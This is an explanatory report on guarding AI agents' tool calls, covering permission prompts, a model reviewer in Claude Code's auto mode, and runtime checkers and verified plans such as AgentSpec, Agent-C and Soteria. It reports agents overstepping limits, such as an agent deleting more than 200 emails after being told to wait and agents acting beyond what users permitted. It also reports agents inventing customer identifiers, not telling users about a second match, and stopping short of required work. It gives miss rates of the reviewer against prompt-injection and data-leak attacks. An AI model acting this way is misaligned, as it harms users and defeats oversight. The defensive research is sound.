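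People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, and participants in the Magentic-UI study often edited the agent's plan before the agent started, usually to add their own preferences. A rejected plan may be inconvenient rather than dangerous, so these findings don't show that people catch more harmful steps by reviewing plans.

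### Letting a model answer the prompts

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a model reviewer. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans. Read-only tools run without review, and so do edits inside the user's project, because the user can undo them with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer.

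The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and text planted in a tool's output can't reach the reviewer. In Michelle's case, the reviewer would see that she asked for a summary and that the agent was trying to send one to an outside address. It could refuse without reading the attacker's message. However, the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as the number of a job to cancel, or made it up.

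Review has two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages:

| Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

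The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. Because the estimate is based on only 52 examples, the true miss rate for real actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but interpreted the user's permission too broadly. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

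When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. But these commands were clearly dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. According to Yan's summary of the results, automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's permission.

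Anthropic later gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. On artificial attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But these attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much auto mode helped. A similar reviewer in OpenAI's Codex had a clearer effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%.

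Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

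A model reviewer also helps less if it refers doubtful actions to an inattentive person. In Yan's study, the model referred all seven actions that went beyond the user's request to people, who then approved 46% of them.

### Telling an agent to ask first

Unlike a gate, an instruction to ask first works only if the model follows it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

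Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox before it deleted more than 200 emails from Yue's much larger real one. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) attributes the failure to compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input limit. The shortened version no longer contained the instruction to wait. A gate on the deletion tool would have held the calls even without that instruction. Ideally, it would have shown Yue the whole list at once, because 200 separate prompts would have encouraged Yue to approve them out of habit.

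*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that agents also have little incentive to ask, because many benchmarks score only the final result. An agent that guesses the right database record gets the same score as one that checked, while an agent that stops to ask may get nothing. The paper proposes that software outside the model block a call when required information is missing, the agent can't confirm an important fact, or the user hasn't authorised that step. The agent then asks a specific question, makes one limited check or hands the task to a person. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, this approach blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, while 75% to 92% of authorised scenarios remained usable.

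### When agents ask without being forced to

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested whether agents stop before an irreversible action when something is unclear. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match that name. The researchers changed only what the search tool returned and measured how often agents went ahead:

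| Search result | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, and only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

When the search result gave the number of reservations, the newest models always looked up the second one and then cancelled neither. Most earlier models stopped only when the result showed both reservations. When the tool gave no sign of a second reservation, even the newest models almost always went ahead with the cancellation, since they had little reason to stop.

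An instruction to do only what the user's words authorise reduced the earlier models' cancellations from 54% to 9% when the tool gave a count, but it also made most of them less likely to act when only one reservation existed. The note had a similar drawback for the newest models, which rarely acted on it even when there was no second reservation.

An agent could also act first and mention the problem while the user can still undo the action. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier models a tool for restoring what they had changed. Models that had previously held back now acted more often, but most didn't tell the user about the second match, so the user would have little reason to undo anything. Of the 12 models that acted when the tool gave a count, 11 mentioned the problem in at most half of those runs.

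In a simulated shop, the customer making a request shared a name and postcode with another customer. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whether it was the right one. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Pausing for review might not have prevented this, because a reviewer who saw only a matching name and postcode would have had no reason to object.

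Changing the lookup tool worked better. The researchers made it require the customer's street and return an account only when the street matched. When users gave their real address, no agent could reach the wrong account, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as when only one customer matched.

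## Does combining a verified plan with checks during the run work better?

The best evidence so far suggests that combining the two works better. In a 2026 test, Soteria, a system that verifies a plan and also checks every call, broke none of its written rules and completed more tasks within those rules than any of four alternatives. But the test doesn't show how much the verified plan contributed, and an earlier system had already achieved full compliance using only runtime checks.

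### What runtime checks achieve alone

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce a small language for runtime rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response:

```
trigger:    the agent requests a bank transfer
condition:  the recipient is not a family member
response:   ask the user
```

A rule can ask the user, stop the agent, run a fixed action or make the model reconsider. Each check takes about one to three milliseconds.

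AgentSpec used rules for 25 kinds of risky code to stop more than 90% of a coding agent's unsafe programs. An agent controlling a household robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in some categories without AgentSpec and none with it. The robot agent's completion rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers based these rules on the test set's descriptions of the risks, which made the test easier than real use.

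The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, which caught 87% of the risky code in cases the model had not seen. Some rules were too broad. When they asked for a rule against dangerous pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls. For example, an online shop's agent may open an order only after identifying the customer, and only if that customer owns the order. Agent-C checks each tool call while the model is still producing it. It translates the trace so far, the proposed call and the rules into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether any continuation of the run could satisfy them all. If none could, Agent-C discards the call.

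With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the call and have the model continue differently. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C requests a new call. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the run compliant. They tested it on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline and a shop:

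| Model | Runs without a violation, unguarded | With Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, unguarded | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Open-weight models complied in 38% of runs on average without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

Agent-C is weaker at enforcing obligations. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and the agent tries to finish with one still open, Agent-C can mark the run as an error but can't make the agent close the file.

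### When blocking doesn't lead to a correct step

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) also used τ-bench, but with much smaller models and no formal rules. The same model that proposed an action also reviewed it against the written policy. The agent could revise a rejected proposal, but after three rejections in a row the last proposal went ahead anyway.

In one setting, the reviewer intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. Yet in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation:

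| Model and domain | Tasks completed, no reviewer | Of all tasks, completed safely | Tasks completed, with reviewer | Of all tasks, completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Rates of safe completion were just as low or lower without the reviewer, so the reviewer didn't cause the low rates. The "tax" in the paper's title is the extra computation. Agents with planning and review used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes.

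Part of the explanation is that blocking a wrong step doesn't show the agent the right one. Sah and colleagues report that after nearly 85% of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and repeated itself or stalled. But these agents failed most tasks even in runs without rejections or tool errors, where they completed 21.3%, compared with 18.7% in runs where the only problem was a rejection.

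The reviewer also missed a common kind of violation. When a customer refused to give identifying details, one agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the shop's system accepted the details. A reviewer that reads only the text of a call can't easily tell an invented identifier from a real one. In retail, GPT-OSS-20B used invented identifiers in 93.7% of its runs, but the reviewer with the policy intervened in fewer than half of all its runs. The 94.1% therefore can't include all the violations that a later audit found. A program could catch invented identifiers by checking whether each identifier had appeared earlier in the trace.

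Dantas and colleagues point out that nobody has replicated this study. Agent-C's results on the same benchmark suggest that precise rules and stronger models can avoid much of the problem.

### Soteria's plan for cancelling a flight

*Soteria*, by researchers at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, gives the agent a verified plan to return to if one of its actions is blocked. A language model first drafts tool contracts and rules from a company's documents, and people correct them. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

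For each request, the model writes a plan as a guarded transition system, which is a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose edges are the steps between them. A step usually includes a tool call. A guard is a condition that must hold before the agent may follow an edge. The graph can't contain loops.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The agent must first check that the customer hasn't already flown any of the flights. In this simplified example, the booking must also be no more than 24 hours old. The model writes this plan:

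```
LOOKUP        fetch the reservation          -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     compute hours since booking    -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES   if hours <= 24                 -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                      -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL     cancel the reservation         -> DONE
```

For each stage $s$, Soteria computes the symbolic state $\Sigma(s)$, which covers everything that could be true at that stage. Dafny then checks the plan in three ways.

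The first check covers tool contracts. If the plan calls tool $a$ at stage $s$ under guard $g$, the tool's precondition $P_a$ must hold:

$$\Sigma(s) \wedge g \;\Rightarrow\; P_a$$

The second is that the plan can't get stuck. Every stage must be reachable, and at least one of the guards $g_1, \dots, g_n$ leading out of it must hold:

$$\Sigma(s) \;\Rightarrow\; g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n$$

The cancellation plan passes this check because the number of hours is always either at most 24 or more than 24.

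Finally, every path through the plan must obey every rule. The rule about flown flights is

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c' \in \text{NoFlown}:\;\; c' \prec c \;\wedge\; \mathit{id}(c') = \mathit{id}(c) \;\wedge\; \mathit{result}(c') = \text{true}$$

This means every cancellation $c$ must come after a check $c'$ on the same reservation, confirming that the customer has not flown any of its flights. Dafny analyzes a log of the calls along each path. On the path to `DONE`, the log contains a cancellation but no such check, so the plan fails verification.

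Soteria reports which rule failed to the model, which can add the missing check before the agent calls any tool. If the plan still fails after eight retries, Soteria uses the best partly verified version and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove.

Soteria also keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. A larger plan can use a sub-plan like a tool, relying only on its contract.

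### Following the plan during the run

The agent receives the plan as a flowchart, which loses branches as results rule them out. For example, if the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the cancellation branch disappears. The agent can still request calls that aren't in the plan, so a monitor checks every call against the tool contracts and the rules before the call runs.

If the agent tries to cancel without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check, and the flowchart shows where the agent can continue. If a tool returns something that violates its contract, Soteria ends the run, because the proof relied on that contract.

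A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan. It would block even a harmless lookup of a second reservation, so the researchers recommend it only where any departure from the plan is unacceptable.

### Results on 207 tasks

The researchers tested Soteria with four models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon, such as managing files and editing documents. They compared it with an unguarded agent, AgentSpec and two other guardrail systems. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule:

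| Model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best alternative | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: best alternative | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

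Soteria's success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, and none of its runs contained violations. Each alternative avoided violations in at most 93% of runs.

The largest gain, for Opus on retail tasks, came partly from making the agent less likely to stop before making a required change. Without guardrails, Opus made the required change to an order in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it handed 23 tasks to a human. In one of these, it found the customer, order and replacement product but stopped before making the exchange. With Soteria's plan, it completed the exchange.

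Success on Toolathlon stayed below 20% for every model. If rule-breaking runs also count, the unguarded Opus agent completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks, compared with 18.6% for Soteria. For Haiku, the figures were 16.3% and 9.3%. So following the rules may still make agents less likely to finish long tasks.

On airline and retail tasks, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as an unguarded agent because it wrote a new plan at every turn of the conversation. With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent with all four models. The researchers credit the plan with reducing wasted steps.

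### What the plan and the monitor each contribute

The researchers also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
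| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan removed only three violations for each model, because an agent can depart from a verified plan and some plans never passed every check. Adding the monitor brought violations to zero.

Sub-plans helped mainly by making plans easier to verify. In a separate comparison using GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans produced a verified plan, compared with 38 of 60 without them. Sub-plans also shortened the typical plan from 11 stages to 8.

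The monitor can't check everything the plan verifier can. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The monitor allows the write because the read can only come later. The plan verifier can confirm before the run that every successful path includes the read.

| Problem | What the verified plan provides | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent skips the check for flown flights | A flowchart that shows the missing step | Blocks the cancellation |
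| The plan never reads a file back after writing it | Nothing, because the verifier rejects it before the run | Finds the omission only at the end |
| The agent needs another route after a block | The remaining steps | Gives the reason for the block |
| A tool breaks its contract | A proof that no longer applies | Ends the run |
| A rule permits something it shouldn't | A valid proof of the wrong rule | Allows the call |

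### Zero violations of the written rules

The last row of this table limits what the main result means. The researchers counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforced, so a working monitor should score 100% almost by design. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The score therefore shows that Soteria enforced its rules, but not that the rules captured the companies' policies.

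At least one rule, as printed in the paper's appendix, is too loose. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The rule's formula allows either amount, and a separate rule requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent could pay the higher amount for a delay without breaking either rule.

### Would the monitor have been enough?

The experiment never tested Soteria's monitor without a plan, so the results can't show how much the plan added to the monitor. The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec, which checks calls against similar rules but has no plan. Over five repeated airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Soteria had only three planning retries in these tests instead of eight, which may have lowered its success rate.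 It had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per test.

Agent-C is stronger evidence that runtime checks can be enough for compliance, because it also reached 100% compliance and raised task success without any plan. *Soteria* discusses Agent-C but doesn't compare against it. Agent-C raised task success by three to five percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most of Soteria's gains are larger, but the models, tasks and rules differ too much to compare the two directly.

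Results from other designs are mixed. VeriGuard worked best when it blocked a forbidden call and asked the agent for a new plan, which supports combining a block with guidance. CaMeL also combines a plan with runtime checks, yet it completed fewer harmless tasks than an undefended agent. One likely reason is that CaMeL must execute its original program, while Soteria can replan at each turn and lets the agent take other permitted steps. The tests also differed, since CaMeL's involved planted instructions and Soteria's measured how well agents follow company rules.

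Having a plan may matter more than proving it correct. On the airline tasks, the unguarded GPT-5.4-mini agent had a success rate of 34%. An unverified plan raised it to 44%, and verifying the plan added two more points. For Gemini, the unverified plan added four points and verification added none. Running the same monitor with no plan, an unverified plan and a verified plan would show whether verification helps enough to justify the extra work.
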